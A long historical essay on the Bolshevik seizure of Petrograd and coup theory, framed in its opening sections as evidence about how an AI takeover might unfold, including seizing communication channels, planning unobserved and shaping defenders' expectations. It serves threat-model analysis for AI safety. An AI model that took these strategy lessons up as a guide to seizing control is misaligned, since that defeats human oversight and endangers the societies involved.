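# The Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd and the Russian Civil War as evidence about AI takeover

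## The two lessons and Russia in 1917

In the October Revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew Russia's government. Armed men acting in the name of an elected workers' and soldiers' council took the capital, Petrograd (now Saint Petersburg), in about two days, and very few people died. The Bolsheviks took far longer to gain control of the rest of the country. The civil war that followed lasted until late 1922, and *Violence to Velvet* (2017), an article in the journal *Slavic Review*, puts its dead at 10.5 million, compared with two million Russian dead in the First World War.

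The October Revolution took place in November by the modern calendar. Russia still used the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind, until the Bolsheviks switched in February 1918. Historians mostly keep the old dates, called Old Style, for 1917. The capital fell between 24 and 26 October (6 and 8 November in the modern calendar), and the February Revolution earlier that year began on 23 February (8 March), International Women's Day.

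The two-day seizure of Petrograd and the five years of civil war suggest two lessons about an AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control over human societies against the will of the people in them. The first is that seizing power is easy, because a small, organised force can take the centre of a state before the much larger forces nominally under the government's command respond. An AI would therefore not need the strength of a state to overthrow one. The second is that it is hard to stay in power, because whoever takes the centre still has to make the country obey, beat armed rivals and find food, labour and soldiers. An AI that had taken a capital would still have to do all of this.

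What people should watch for depends on whether an AI takeover would more closely resemble the October seizure of Petrograd or the civil war that followed. If it resembled October, an AI would need only fairly modest capabilities to be dangerous. It would have to plan unobserved, seize a few communication channels and keep the defenders from acting. Warning would come late, and the useful defences would be those protecting a small number of critical points. If it resembled the civil war, an AI would also have to run supply, production and armed force across a whole territory for years, which would give people time to notice and resist. That is only partly comforting, because Russians also had time to resist and millions of them died during the war.

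No writer on AI appears to have discussed 1917 at length. There are only scattered forum remarks and general claims about coups, such as those in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which concerns a small group of people using advanced AI to seize a state. One forum post, *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief*, lists 1917 as a possible case of a pattern in which several factions want a regime gone, it falls, and the faction that is "adept and prepared to seize power" takes over. The post presents this as a conjecture, and its author admits to not knowing the history of Iran's revolution, the main example. This report reconstructs the two lessons, in the form given above, from such material.

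The underlying disagreement is real, though, and it appears in a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The exchange is in the comments on *The window for political revolution is closing soon*, which argues that ordinary people will lose the power to revolt once artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes their labour unnecessary and guards the state. One commenter distinguished two ways in which revolutions have succeeded. In October 1917, the commenter said, the Bolsheviks used better information and a disciplined armed vanguard to carry out a "decapitation strike" and take over the existing state machinery. In China, the Communists first built their own state, governed better with it than their enemies did, and then won a war. Another commenter replied that October was a coup, followed by several years of civil war before the Bolsheviks won, and that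 it looks like the obvious turning point mostly because Soviet historians later made it look that way.

Both commenters could accept the same list of events, but they differ over which event decided the outcome, and so over what anyone who fears a takeover should study. On whether Russia belongs in a different category from China, the reply has the stronger argument, because the Bolsheviks also needed a war. But they fought theirs from the capital and as a government, unlike the Chinese Communists, and the reply gives no reason to think this advantage was small. Both commenters were discussing people rising against whoever controls AGI, and they agreed that both methods would fail by then. Neither takes the further step of applying 1917 to a takeover by AI systems.

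### Seizure and holding, coup and revolution

People disagree partly because they use one word for several things. *Seizure* means taking the buildings, communications and people through which a central government acts, as when armed men occupy the central telegraph office so that ministers can no longer send orders. *Holding* means staying in power afterwards, which involves being obeyed, defeating armed rivals and extracting food, labour and soldiers. For example, a new government is holding power when a village hundreds of kilometres from the capital hands over grain to its agents, willingly or at gunpoint.

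A *coup* is a sudden illegal seizure of central power by a small group, usually with part of the armed forces. General Lavr Kornilov was attempting a coup in August 1917 if he sent troops towards Petrograd to make himself head of the government, as the prime minister came to believe. *Violence to Velvet* borrows a definition of *revolution* as the "forcible overthrow of a government through mass mobilization" in order to create new political institutions. The fall of the tsar in February 1917, after a general strike and a mutiny of the capital's soldiers, is a clear example.

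October can be called a coup or a revolution, depending on how broadly one defines the event. The occupation of the capital looks like a coup. *Violence to Velvet* argues that October was "a revolution, not simply a coup d'état", because mass movements of workers, peasants, soldiers and sailors had been pushing towards it since February and because the old government had lost its authority before anyone overthrew it. The article is openly sympathetic to the Bolsheviks' aims, and its verdict on who began the violence calls for some caution. But its point about lost authority does not depend on that sympathy, and it limits the lesson that seizure is easy. Removing a government that few people obey takes little force, so the ease of the Bolshevik seizure is weak evidence of how hard it would be to remove a government that people do obey.

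### A state losing its grip

Russia had been at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1914. By 1917 industrial output had fallen by more than a third since the war began, and real wages had dropped to about half their 1913 level. Petrograd was short of bread. On 23 February (8 March) women marching for equal rights and textile workers protesting over food filled the streets, and within two days the city was close to a general strike. From 26 February (11 March) soldiers of the garrison, the army units stationed in and around the capital, defied orders to march against the crowds and joined the protesters, bringing their weapons. Nicholas II abdicated on 2 March (15 March). The fighting had killed more than 1,400 people in Petrograd. The February Revolution is not called a coup, but it was much bloodier in the capital than the Bolshevik seizure of power that October.

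Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, asks why a monarchy that had held off almost the whole of society for over a year in 1905 fell in early 1917 after a few days of pressure in one city. On the newer interpretation he describes, the generals were part of the reason. Six of the seven front commanders telegraphed the tsar to demand that he go, hoping to save the war effort. Eight months before October, the commanders of the state's armed force had already declined to use it to defend the tsar, and he was gone in little more than a week.

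Two bodies took his place, at first in opposite wings of the same palace. Politicians from the Duma, the weak tsarist parliament, formed the Provisional Government, an unelected cabinet that was to rule until a Constituent Assembly could meet. Socialists convened the Petrograd Soviet, which became the most powerful of the country's soviets, or elected councils of workers', soldiers' or peasants' deputies. The Soviet's leaders stayed out of the cabinet and set conditions for supporting it. These included abolishing the police and guaranteeing that no one would disarm the units that had joined the revolution or send them to the front. The ministers had little choice but to agree, so they gave up their police and their freedom to move the capital's soldiers from the start.

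This arrangement, in which the Provisional Government held office while many people obeyed the soviets, became known as *dual power*. *Dual Power* (2014), an entry in the scholarly First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, gives the standard account, in which the government was responsible for running the country while the Soviet controlled the troops, the railways and the telegraph.

Order No. 1 shows how this worked in the army. A crowd of soldiers drafted it at the Soviet's headquarters on 1 March (14 March), the day before the new cabinet announced itself, and the press printed it the next morning. Izvestiia's *Order No. I* (1917) has seven short articles. Every company, regiment and warship was to elect a committee. The committees were to control all rifles, machine guns and armoured cars, and were "in no case" to hand them to officers, even on demand. Soldiers were to carry out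 the orders of the Duma's military commission only where these did not conflict with the Soviet's. This rule amounted to a veto, which is narrower than the requirement of Soviet approval described by 1914-1918-online. The order also demanded the strictest discipline on duty, but officers who did not control the weapons had little means of enforcing it. A minister who wanted to use the garrison now had to persuade its committees.

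Lenin returned from exile in April. In *Lenin on Dual Power*, an article for the party newspaper *Pravda* of 9 April (22 April), Lenin (1917) described the soviets as a second government, "weak and embryonic" but growing. He wrote that the Provisional Government ought to fall, but that nobody could overthrow it yet because the Soviet's support kept it in office. He argued that his party first had to win over the majority of the workers, and he explicitly rejected the seizure of power by a minority, whether on principle or because he thought it was too early.

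Historians have since questioned the term "dual power". Read denies that there was dual power at all, since the Soviet recognised the Provisional Government as the government and behaved like a pressure group. 1914-1918-online collects other objections. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa suggests that the Soviet could not be sure of its own authority, because it had neither cohesive troops nor an administration. Sarah Badcock found the two sets of institutions working closely together in Nizhnii Novgorod and Kazan. Orlando Figes maintains that all central power was breaking down and that improvised committees of every kind were replacing it in the provinces. The standard picture still holds reasonably well for Petrograd, because what matters there is whom the soldiers would follow, and Order No. 1 had largely settled that. Figes's picture is the better guide to the provinces. It is hard to reconcile with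 the idea of a decapitation strike that captures a working state, because by the autumn there was not much of a working state under the central government.

Discipline was also breaking down in the army at the front. General Alekseev (1917), in *Breakdown of Discipline on the Front*, told the war minister in April that two of the fronts had reported 7,688 deserters in a single week, a figure he thought far too low. An army of millions could withstand several times that number. The more serious problem he described was that offenders no longer cared about punishment, because they were convinced it would not come. Alekseev disliked the new committees and had reason to exaggerate, but later events supported his account. An offensive in June failed badly, and in September the sailors of the Baltic Fleet declared through their elected committee that they would no longer carry out the government's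 commands.

Peasants started small. Read's examples are stolen firewood, animals grazing on landowners' fields and rents cut without consent. By the middle of the year peasants had something like a veto over how landowners ran their estates. The first big wave of outright land seizures came in September and October. By then the movement had reached 482 of the country's 624 counties, and the detachments the government sent to punish villages only enraged the peasants. No party in Petrograd directed the seizures. Any later government that wanted grain would have to deal with the peasants who had taken the land.

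The Bolsheviks benefited from all of this, late but quickly. The party grew from about 24,000 members in February to about 200,000 by September, still a tiny number in an empire of well over a hundred million people. In May they held only 12 of the 72 seats on the Petrograd Soviet's executive committee. The moderate socialists who dominated it, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries, had by then sent some of their leaders into the cabinet to prop it up, and they came to share the blame for the continuing war and the lack of land reform. The Bolsheviks offered "Peace, Land, and Bread" and all power to the soviets.

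The Bolsheviks lost ground after the armed demonstrations in July, but more than recovered it after Kornilov's failed march on the capital at the end of August. On 31 August (13 September) the Petrograd Soviet adopted a Bolshevik resolution on the question of power. Moscow's soviet did the same on 5 September (18 September), and on 25 September (8 October) the Petrograd Soviet elected Leon Trotsky, by now a leading Bolshevik, as its chairman. Majorities in the soviets of the two largest cities were far from a majority of the country, but they removed the support that, as Lenin had argued in April, the Provisional Government depended on. From a safe house in Helsinki, Lenin now began pressing his party to take power in the soviets' name, a demand that, according to Read, mystified and alarmed its Central Committee.

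## How Petrograd was taken, and by how many

In letters of 12 and 14 September (25 and 27 September), Lenin urged the party to immediately surround the theatre where a national political conference was meeting, take the Peter and Paul Fortress and the city's telephone and telegraph exchanges, and arrest the ministers and the army's General Staff. The Central Committee seems to have considered burning the letters, but voted to keep one copy of each. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, thinks the delay was very lucky for the Bolsheviks, because a rising in September might well have ended in disaster.

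On 10 October (23 October) Lenin, who had returned to the city illegally, persuaded the Central Committee to put an armed uprising on the agenda. The vote was ten to two, with Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev against. Even then, hardly anyone prepared for an uprising. On 15 October (28 October) the party's city committee heard from 19 district representatives. Eight thought the workers and soldiers of their districts were ready to fight, six could not tell, and five reported no wish to take part. Speakers complained that the Red Guards, the volunteer detachments of armed factory workers, were badly organised and that weapons and ammunition were short. Several added that people would answer a call from the Soviet but not from the party.

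The plan was also poorly concealed. On 18 October (31 October), a week before the government fell, Kamenev came close to revealing it in a newspaper. The British Embassy heard that an insurrection was coming and asked about it. According to Trotsky, the foreign minister assured the ambassador over lunch that nothing of the kind was possible. The warning in Petrograd came early, but the ministers either did not believe it or could not act on it. This counts against the suggestion in the first section that warning would come late if an AI takeover resembled October.

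### The dispute over the garrison

The government gave the Bolsheviks the cause they lacked. On 5 October (18 October) Kerensky told the commander of the Petrograd Military District, Georgy Polkovnikov, to prepare his troops for transfer to the front. On 9 October (22 October) the commander of the Northern Front repeated the order, saying that the capital needed defending from the Germans. But Russia's military leaders do not seem to have expected an early German attack. Rabinowitch concludes that Kerensky's government was using the German threat as an excuse to get rid of its most unruly regiments.

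The soldiers thought so too, and the Bolsheviks encouraged them. Nearly all the major regiments that had refused to follow the party in July now rejected the government and pledged support to the Petrograd Soviet. The ministers had most trusted the Cossacks and the regiments that the government had rushed in from the front after July, but these units either declared themselves neutral or sided with the Soviet.

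A Menshevik, Mark Broido, proposed the committee that later overthrew the government. He was asking the soldiers to prepare for the transfer, and he wanted the Soviet to set up a committee to draw up a defence plan they could trust. The Bolsheviks took over the idea, and the Military Revolutionary Committee was formed on 16 October (29 October). It had about 66 members: 48 Bolsheviks, 14 Left Socialist Revolutionaries (the radical wing of that party) and four anarchists. The Bolsheviks chose a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, Pavel Lazimir, as its first chairman so that it would not look like a party organ. Trotsky and the leaders of the Bolsheviks' Military Organisation, the party's branch for soldiers, effectively ran the committee from 20 October (2 November), when it started work.

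Rabinowitch and Trotsky both describe the committee as an organ of the Soviet. Kulegin, in *October Revolution (October Armed Revolt) of 1917*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of St Petersburg, instead writes that a Bolshevik party meeting elected it on 16 October, with five members, including Stalin. Those five men were evidently a separate party group. The distinction mattered because soldiers who would not have acted for the party accepted orders from a committee of the Soviet.

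The committee first sent its own commissars to replace the government's at the main garrison units, the arms depots and other important points. Many of the new commissars were young officers whom the government had held in prison since July. Between 20 and 22 October (2 and 4 November) the troops welcomed nearly all of them enthusiastically. On the evening of 21 October (3 November) a delegation told Polkovnikov that the committee must have the right to approve every order to the troops. He refused. The committee then got almost the whole garrison to agree that any order the committee had not signed was invalid.

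Formally, this went only a little further than Order No. 1, which since March had let soldiers ignore any order that conflicted with the Soviet's. But Rabinowitch points out that the moderate socialists who ran the Soviet until the autumn had supported the government and very rarely questioned its orders to the garrison. The people who now held the veto openly wanted the government removed.

The Peter and Paul Fortress, across the river from the Winter Palace, went over to the committee's side on 23 October (5 November). Its commander had resisted the committee's commissar, so Trotsky went there and spoke to the soldiers. *Marx's Theory of Revolutions*, a blog that retells Trotsky's history, says this secured the fortress's artillery and 100,000 rifles for the Red Guards. But *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R*, the Soviet official history, reports that workers in one district picked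 up shovels a few days later because there were not enough rifles, so either the figure is too high or not all the rifles reached people who wanted them.

The committee's headquarters, a former girls' school called the Smolny, was weakly guarded at this point. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist who wrote a memoir of the revolution, thought that a good detachment of 500 men could have finished off the Smolny and everyone in it on the 23rd or that night. Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, concedes that this was possible but asks where the government would have found 500 such men. He adds that Lenin was elsewhere, that the fortress and the cruiser *Aurora* had their own headquarters, and that the first shot would have brought out tens of thousands of people. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the reports his own party's district workers had given a week before. His doubt about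 the 500 men is better supported, since Kerensky never found them.

Trotsky later judged that the outcome was "three-fourths, if not nine-tenths, settled" once the committee commanded the garrison and controlled the arms supply, which it did by 23 October. Rabinowitch largely agrees. On this view, most of the seizure had already happened through votes in barracks and countersigned orders, and taking buildings over the next two days completed it.

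### From 24 to 26 October

Kerensky acted first. At six in the morning on 24 October, officer cadets took over the printing house of the Bolshevik newspaper *Rabochii put'*. The government also closed a second Bolshevik paper and two right-wing ones, and ordered the arrest of the committee's members. The committee sent soldiers from the Lithuanian Regiment and a sapper battalion, who retook the printing house within hours. Kerensky's raids had given the Bolsheviks something to defend. Until then, most of their leaders, Trotsky included, had probably cared more about appearing to defend the Soviet than about bringing down the government before the Second Congress of Soviets opened on the 25th.

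In the afternoon he ordered the bridges over the Neva raised, which would have cut the workers' districts off from the centre. Red Guards reached most of them in time and held all but two. At about five o'clock the committee's forces took the Central Telegraph Office, and by the end of the day Red Guards held the telegraph news agency and the Baltic Station. Lenin wrote that evening that it did not matter who took power, the committee or "some other institution", by which he meant the party's Central Committee. Then he left his hiding place and went to the Smolny.

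In the early hours of 25 October the committee's forces occupied the main post office, the Nikolaevsky and Warsaw stations, the power station, the telephone exchange and the State Bank. The *Aurora* anchored near the Nikolaevsky Bridge at half past three. Trotsky quotes a report to Kerensky that the Bolsheviks were carrying out their plan and "meeting nowhere the slightest resistance" from government troops.

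At ten in the morning the committee prematurely announced that it had deposed the Provisional Government, whose ministers were still sitting in the Winter Palace. Kerensky had just driven out of the city to look for loyal troops at the front. The committee's forces then closed the Pre-Parliament, an advisory assembly that the government had set up, and by evening they also held the Admiralty. Trams ran all day, and the theatres and cinemas stayed open.

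Taking the palace was the clumsiest part of the operation. Trotsky, who had every reason to praise the operation, agrees with Sukhanov that a sudden attack before dawn or in the morning would almost certainly have worked, because only the usual detachment of cadets was on guard. The three men in charge had little or no experience of command. They overestimated the defence and spent most of the day completing a huge encirclement, while more cadets, Cossacks and a company of the Women's Battalion entered the palace. Nobody checked the fortress's guns until it was time to use them, and the committee issued ultimatums but let the deadlines pass.

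The attackers had surrounded the palace by about six in the evening, and from then on more defenders left than were lost in the fighting. At a quarter past six a large group of artillery cadets left with their guns. The committee delivered an ultimatum at seven. At eight some 200 Cossacks left for their barracks. At about twenty to ten the *Aurora* fired a single blank round, and the attack began. The first groups got inside the palace between half past ten and eleven, depending on the account. Accounts also differ on whether the women's company, which numbered about 140, surrendered at ten o'clock or stayed until the end. At ten past two in the morning of 26 October the attackers arrested the ministers in a small dining room and disarmed the remaining defenders. There are no reliable figures for how many defenders were left by then.

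The film and paintings of a great storming were made later. In 1920 the Bolsheviks staged a re-enactment in front of 100,000 spectators, and official films copied it.

Kulegin counts 46 dead and about 50 wounded in Petrograd during "the October events", but doesn't say when these began or ended. The total may therefore include casualties from 29 October (11 November), when cadets rose against the new government and the city saw shelling and street fighting. Other accounts report only a few wounded in the seizure itself. Even 46 deaths is about a thirtieth of the number in the capital during the February Revolution.

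The Second Congress of Soviets opened at the Smolny on the 25th, during the siege. Of its 670 delegates, about 300 were Bolsheviks and nearly 100 were Left Socialist Revolutionaries who also supported the overthrow. Together they had a majority of about 60 per cent. The Mensheviks and the other Socialist Revolutionaries called the seizure illegal and walked out. When news came that the palace had fallen, the remaining delegates voted to transfer power to the soviets. The next day they approved decrees on peace and land and elected a new cabinet, the Council of People's Commissars, headed by Lenin.

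The walkout helped Lenin. Robert Daniels argues in *Red October* that the break with the moderate socialists left Lenin free to form an all-Bolshevik government, which would otherwise have been impossible, and Rabinowitch finds this persuasive. If they are right, the armed action of 24 and 25 October did a great deal to decide who replaced Kerensky, though it may have added little to his defeat.

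### How many people took part

Figures from historians and participants do not support the claim that a few thousand Red Guards took a capital of 2.7 million people, although part of it is right. If the claim were accurate, it would seem to be very strong evidence that seizing power is easy.

The best-known estimate of how many people took part is Trotsky's. He puts it at "hardly more than 25 or 30 thousand at the most", which is about one per cent of the city's population. His estimate covers the 24 hours from two in the morning on 25 October, so it leaves out the struggle for the bridges and the telegraph office on the 24th. He gives no breakdown or source, so this is a leader's impression rather than a count.

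Trotsky was also defending himself. He had directed the seizure, and he wrote his history in exile after losing to Stalin. Opponents said that a handful of conspirators had stolen power, while official Soviet historians described "thick masses" of workers in the streets. Trotsky replied to both that the final operation was small because the Bolsheviks already had an overwhelming majority behind them, and that hundreds of thousands had taken part in the two weeks before. The larger number helped his political case. He had less to gain from the smaller number for the final operation, which also fits everyone's reports of quiet streets, and I would not expect it to be wildly wrong.

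The Soviet official history needs more caution because it describes the workers' "supreme heroism" and "unprecedented enthusiasm" and presents an entire working class in arms. In *Hur bolsjevikerna segrade* (2017), Rabinowitch notes that Soviet historians treated October as the legitimate expression of the will of Petrograd's revolutionary masses, an interpretation that favours high estimates of how many took part. In the introduction to *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, the Swedish edition of his main book on 1917, Rabinowitch (1976) says that many Western historians, by contrast, tended to see October as either an accident or a well-executed coup without significant mass support. He rejects both versions, and his study of the garrison gives no total for those who acted.

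General accounts commonly list 20,000 to 30,000 Red Guards and 10,000 sailors on the Bolshevik side. That makes 30,000 to 40,000 people, which is above Trotsky's range even without counting soldiers. The list probably gives the total size of the forces, while Trotsky was estimating how many of them took an active part. The figure for the sailors is also doubtful. It matches accounts in which ten warships brought ten thousand men, but other accounts mention mainly five destroyers, whose crews would make up only a small part of that number.

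Red Guard membership is a loose measure of how many people took part, because a member could be on the list without having a rifle or turning out on the night. The *Statute of the Red Workers' Guard* (Petrograd City Conference of the Workers' Guard, 1917), dated 23 October, admitted workers recommended by a socialist party, factory committee or trade union, and required them to attend training. It included a rule about members who missed three sessions in a row, which suggests that attendance was a problem.

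The table separates the people who acted from those who could have.

| Group | Number | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, whole city | 25,000–30,000 at most | The 24 hours to 2 a.m. on 26 October | Trotsky's estimate, without a breakdown |
| Acted, Winter Palace | About 11,000 | Soldiers, sailors and Red Guards in the operation | Kulegin |
| Armed and available, Red Guards | Over 20,000 | Strength, not turnout | Kulegin; general accounts give 20,000–30,000 |
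| Armed and available, sailors | 10,000 | Strength; doubtful | General accounts |
| Garrison, mostly neutral in practice | About 150,000 | All troops in and around the city, including the minority who acted | Rabinowitch and Kulegin |
| Defenders, whole city | About 10,000 | Troops the government counted on | Kulegin |
| Defenders, Winter Palace | About 2,700 | The palace garrison before the departures | Kulegin; other accounts say about 3,000 |

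Published estimates of the garrison's size vary widely, partly because historians disagree about which outlying units to include. Rabinowitch puts it at 215,000 to 300,000 men in February and thinks transfers to the front may have reduced it to about 150,000 by the autumn. Many of the garrison's units were short of weapons.

Of the 10,000 men the government counted on, about 7,000 were cadets and 1,000 were students at officers' schools. The rest were Cossacks and "shock troops", volunteers for assault units. Only about a quarter of the total were ever in the palace, where the attackers outnumbered them by roughly four to one even before the defenders began to leave. Some accounts put the attacking force at 40,000, but that exceeds Trotsky's estimate for the whole city and can hardly be right unless it includes bystanders.

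Kulegin's 11,000 attackers include the Pavlovsky and Keksgolmsky regiments, a Baltic naval unit and sailors from the island base of Kronstadt, as well as Red Guards. So "a few thousand Red Guards" understates the number who attacked the palace and leaves out the soldiers and sailors. The phrase fits the night before better, when Trotsky writes that "comparatively small armed detachments" took the telephone exchange, the bank and the other key buildings. Workers did much of this. A few thousand people could plausibly have done it, but that is an inference, because none of these accounts gives the number of men at each building.

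A Soviet survey gives a rough minimum for the number who took part. According to *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, researchers in 1932 surveyed 2,274 former Petrograd Red Guards who had taken part in the October insurrection, nearly 40 per cent of whom had been under 23 at the time. Fifteen years and a civil war had passed, so the original number was probably well above 2,274. But veterans had good reason to claim a part in October, and the survey may include men who only joined the fighting against Kerensky's troops a few days later.

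By a rough estimate, at least 120,000 of the garrison's soldiers took no part. That figure assumes that all of Trotsky's 30,000 came from the garrison. Many were workers and sailors, so the real number of inactive soldiers must have been higher. They stayed inactive even though most had pledged themselves to the Soviet and they outnumbered the men the government counted on by at least twelve to one.

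## Why a small force was enough

A small force was enough mainly because most of Petrograd's soldiers never left their barracks. A *neutral unit*, meaning an armed unit that fights for neither side while power changes hands, adds nothing to either side's strength, however many rifles it has. The outcome then depends on the units that do act, and there may be very few of them.

An invented example shows how much neutral troops can matter. Suppose a capital has 100 military units of equal strength. Five act for the rebels, three act for the government and 92 stay in barracks. The rebels have a twentieth of the army, but they outnumber the units opposing them by five to three. If three of the neutral units, about 3 per cent, obeyed the government after all, it would outnumber the rebels by six to five, which could reverse the result.

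Three of the 92 units would probably be enough to defeat the rebels if they joined the government's side, but marching alone is dangerous. Suppose one of the 92 commanders mildly prefers the government. If he marches alone, his side has four units against five. He will probably lose, and the winners will punish him. If two others march as well, his side has six units and probably wins. His best choice depends on what he expects the other commanders to do, and they face the same problem. They will all stay in barracks if they expect the rest to stay, and they can safely march if they all expect several others to march. Either way, their expectation turns out to be right, so the same 100 units, with the same political opinions, can produce either result. The rebels therefore have to beat three units and also keep 92 commanders thinking that nobody else is about to move.

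### What soldiers expect of each other

Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to do what the others are doing. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses it to explain why some military coups succeed and others fail. He thinks soldiers back whichever side they expect to win, so plotters succeed by making other soldiers expect them to succeed. He argues against two older views, that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* briefly summarizes both. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI-enabled coups, relies on Singh's theory in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

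Singh spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and also analysed attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he says there is no evidence that popular opinion affects coups. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their men, and both were reasons to join the likely winner. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or start a firefight with other soldiers, which would explain why most coups involve few deaths.

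Singh described how plotters usually carry out a coup in a radio interview, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. They first make it unclear whether the government is still in charge. They then take the main radio and television stations, shut down the others and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but it becomes true if the commanders of other units believe it and go along. Singh calls this "making a fact". He also said that stronger plotters carry out quieter and less bloody coups, since weak plotters have to make up for their weakness with violence.

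The method can also work against a coup. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. On Singh's account, as Orbach retells it, Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had no support and that troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their own soldiers would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament building.

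October 1917 seems to fit this pattern. The Military Revolutionary Committee moved early to seize the telegraph and telephones, and announced its victory before it had taken the Winter Palace.

Singh's findings about rank are harder to reconcile with October. He divides coups into those from the top of the army (usually led by generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) and the bottom (captains and below, including ordinary soldiers). Of the 471 attempts in his data, 238 succeeded. According to Orbach, Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed the higher their leaders' rank. Singh's explanation is that generals have the connections and influence to convince others that the outcome is already settled.

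*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) reports success rates for a similar comparison, using 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It separates officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, from other officers. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts (about 146 of 191), and other officers in 29 per cent (about 83 of 286). These categories do not match rank exactly. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he pushed aside Egypt's General Naguib in 1954, but he counts as elite because he sat in the junta.

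These figures are some evidence about seizing power but almost none about holding it. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of a successful coup, which requires the plotters to displace the government for at least one week and replace it with a substantively different one. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days. The Bolsheviks would have passed either test by the first week of November, with the whole civil war still ahead of them.

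Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose their moment and act only when their prospects seem to justify the risk of hanging. In his model, a success rate near one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept and reveals little about how weak governments are. The data omit the many groups that considered their chances and did not try, so the figures also do not mean that a small group picked at random would have an even chance of taking a capital.

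One objection to Singh's theory, from Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*, is that generals may succeed more often simply because they control more troops, which would support the view of coups as battles. Majors and colonels command the fighting units directly and still succeed less often, which is fairly good evidence against this explanation. But generals can give orders to colonels, so the evidence is not conclusive.

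The Strategy Bridge review raises a more serious problem, which is that loyalty seems to have mattered more than expectations in Ghana in 1967. Plotters there gained control of the messages going out and nearly succeeded, until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The review also suggests that plotters' messages may be convincing only if soldiers or the public already regard the government as illegitimate. Orbach makes a related point with two coup attempts from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. Soldiers in both cases cared who would win, but their beliefs about who had the right to give orders shaped their expectations.

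### Malaparte's squad and Trotsky's garrison

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued in *Coup d'État: The Technique of Revolution* (1931) that a small trained squad had won in October by seizing the services that a modern city depends on. He thought that Lenin's strategy depended on conditions in Russia but Trotsky's tactics did not, and that the Bolsheviks would have succeeded just as well against the French statesman Raymond Poincaré as they did against Kerensky. If he was right, it hardly mattered which side the garrison preferred.

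Trotsky thought the book absurd, although it flattered him. He asked what Lenin's strategy had been for if his own tactics worked in any circumstances. He agreed that the Red Guards had occupied the post office, the telegraph and other institutions, but said they could do so only because the garrison "supported or at least did not hinder them". By the eve of the insurrection, the government could still use the telephones, the telegraph and the State Bank, but it no longer had the soldiers to keep them. The committee received daily reports on every part of the garrison and could telephone a regiment's elected committee or send it a commissar with orders. Trotsky said this put it in a position like that of a government headquarters and very unlike that of a group of conspirators.

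Trotsky was not a neutral judge of Malaparte's version, because it made the Bolsheviks look like a gang of technicians and came close to Stalin's 1924 charge that Trotsky was portraying Lenin as a Blanquist. Auguste Blanqui was a French revolutionary who trusted in well-organised conspiracies. Trotsky agreed with Blanqui that an insurrection needs a plan and a conspiracy, but he denied that an active minority, however well organised, could seize power regardless of the condition of the country.

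His evidence is more reliable than his motives, because much of it comes from meetings before the seizure, when the party needed to know how soldiers would really behave. On 16 October (29 October) a speaker reported that people in Petrograd's Moscow district would come out if the Soviet called them, but not if the party did. Another said that across the city nobody was eager to go into the streets, but everyone would answer the Soviet's call. A third objected that some would also come out for the party. Two days later, delegates from the garrison's regiments said that they were waiting for the Soviet's summons. None of them mentioned the party, even though Bolsheviks led many of the units. The grenadier regiment would act only on orders from the Congress of Soviets.

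Members of one squad of lorry drivers refused to vote for an insurrection. The Bolsheviks among them then proposed that the squad back neither the Bolsheviks nor the Mensheviks but carry out whatever the Second Congress of Soviets demanded, and this passed. In Moscow, where the garrison had voted 90 per cent Bolshevik in September, party delegates said it was hard to know whether the troops would obey the party's committee, but that they might all come if the Soviet called them.

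Trotsky explains this by dividing the party's supporters into layers. Those who would follow the party itself were mainly industrial workers. Most soldiers supported the Bolsheviks only when the party acted through the soviets. More conservative workers, some Cossacks and many peasants followed the soviets despite their Bolshevik leaders. In September, Lenin had wanted to act in the party's name. Working through the Soviet was slower, but it brought in far more people.

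The Soviet's authority can also explain why the October seizure succeeded even though its directors were mostly civilians or very junior officers, whose rank would suggest a poor chance of success under Singh's theory. A general's rank is useful in a coup largely because each soldier expects the others to obey him. In Petrograd, the Soviet's name created the same expectation. The regiments' delegates heard one another promise to follow the Soviet, and nearly the whole garrison then agreed to treat any order without the committee's signature as invalid. Each regiment therefore knew roughly what the others would do before anyone had taken a building. Singh thinks broadcasts matter for the same reason, because everyone who hears one knows that others have heard it too, but he does not himself apply this argument to 1917.

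Petrograd was far from the invented example. By the previous section's estimates, at most 30,000 people acted for the committee, the government counted on about 10,000 men, and at least 120,000 soldiers stayed out. The government would have needed about 20,000 of those soldiers, or one in six, to match the committee's numbers, whereas one unit in 46 was enough in the example. It would also have had to find them in regiments that had just voted to ignore its orders.

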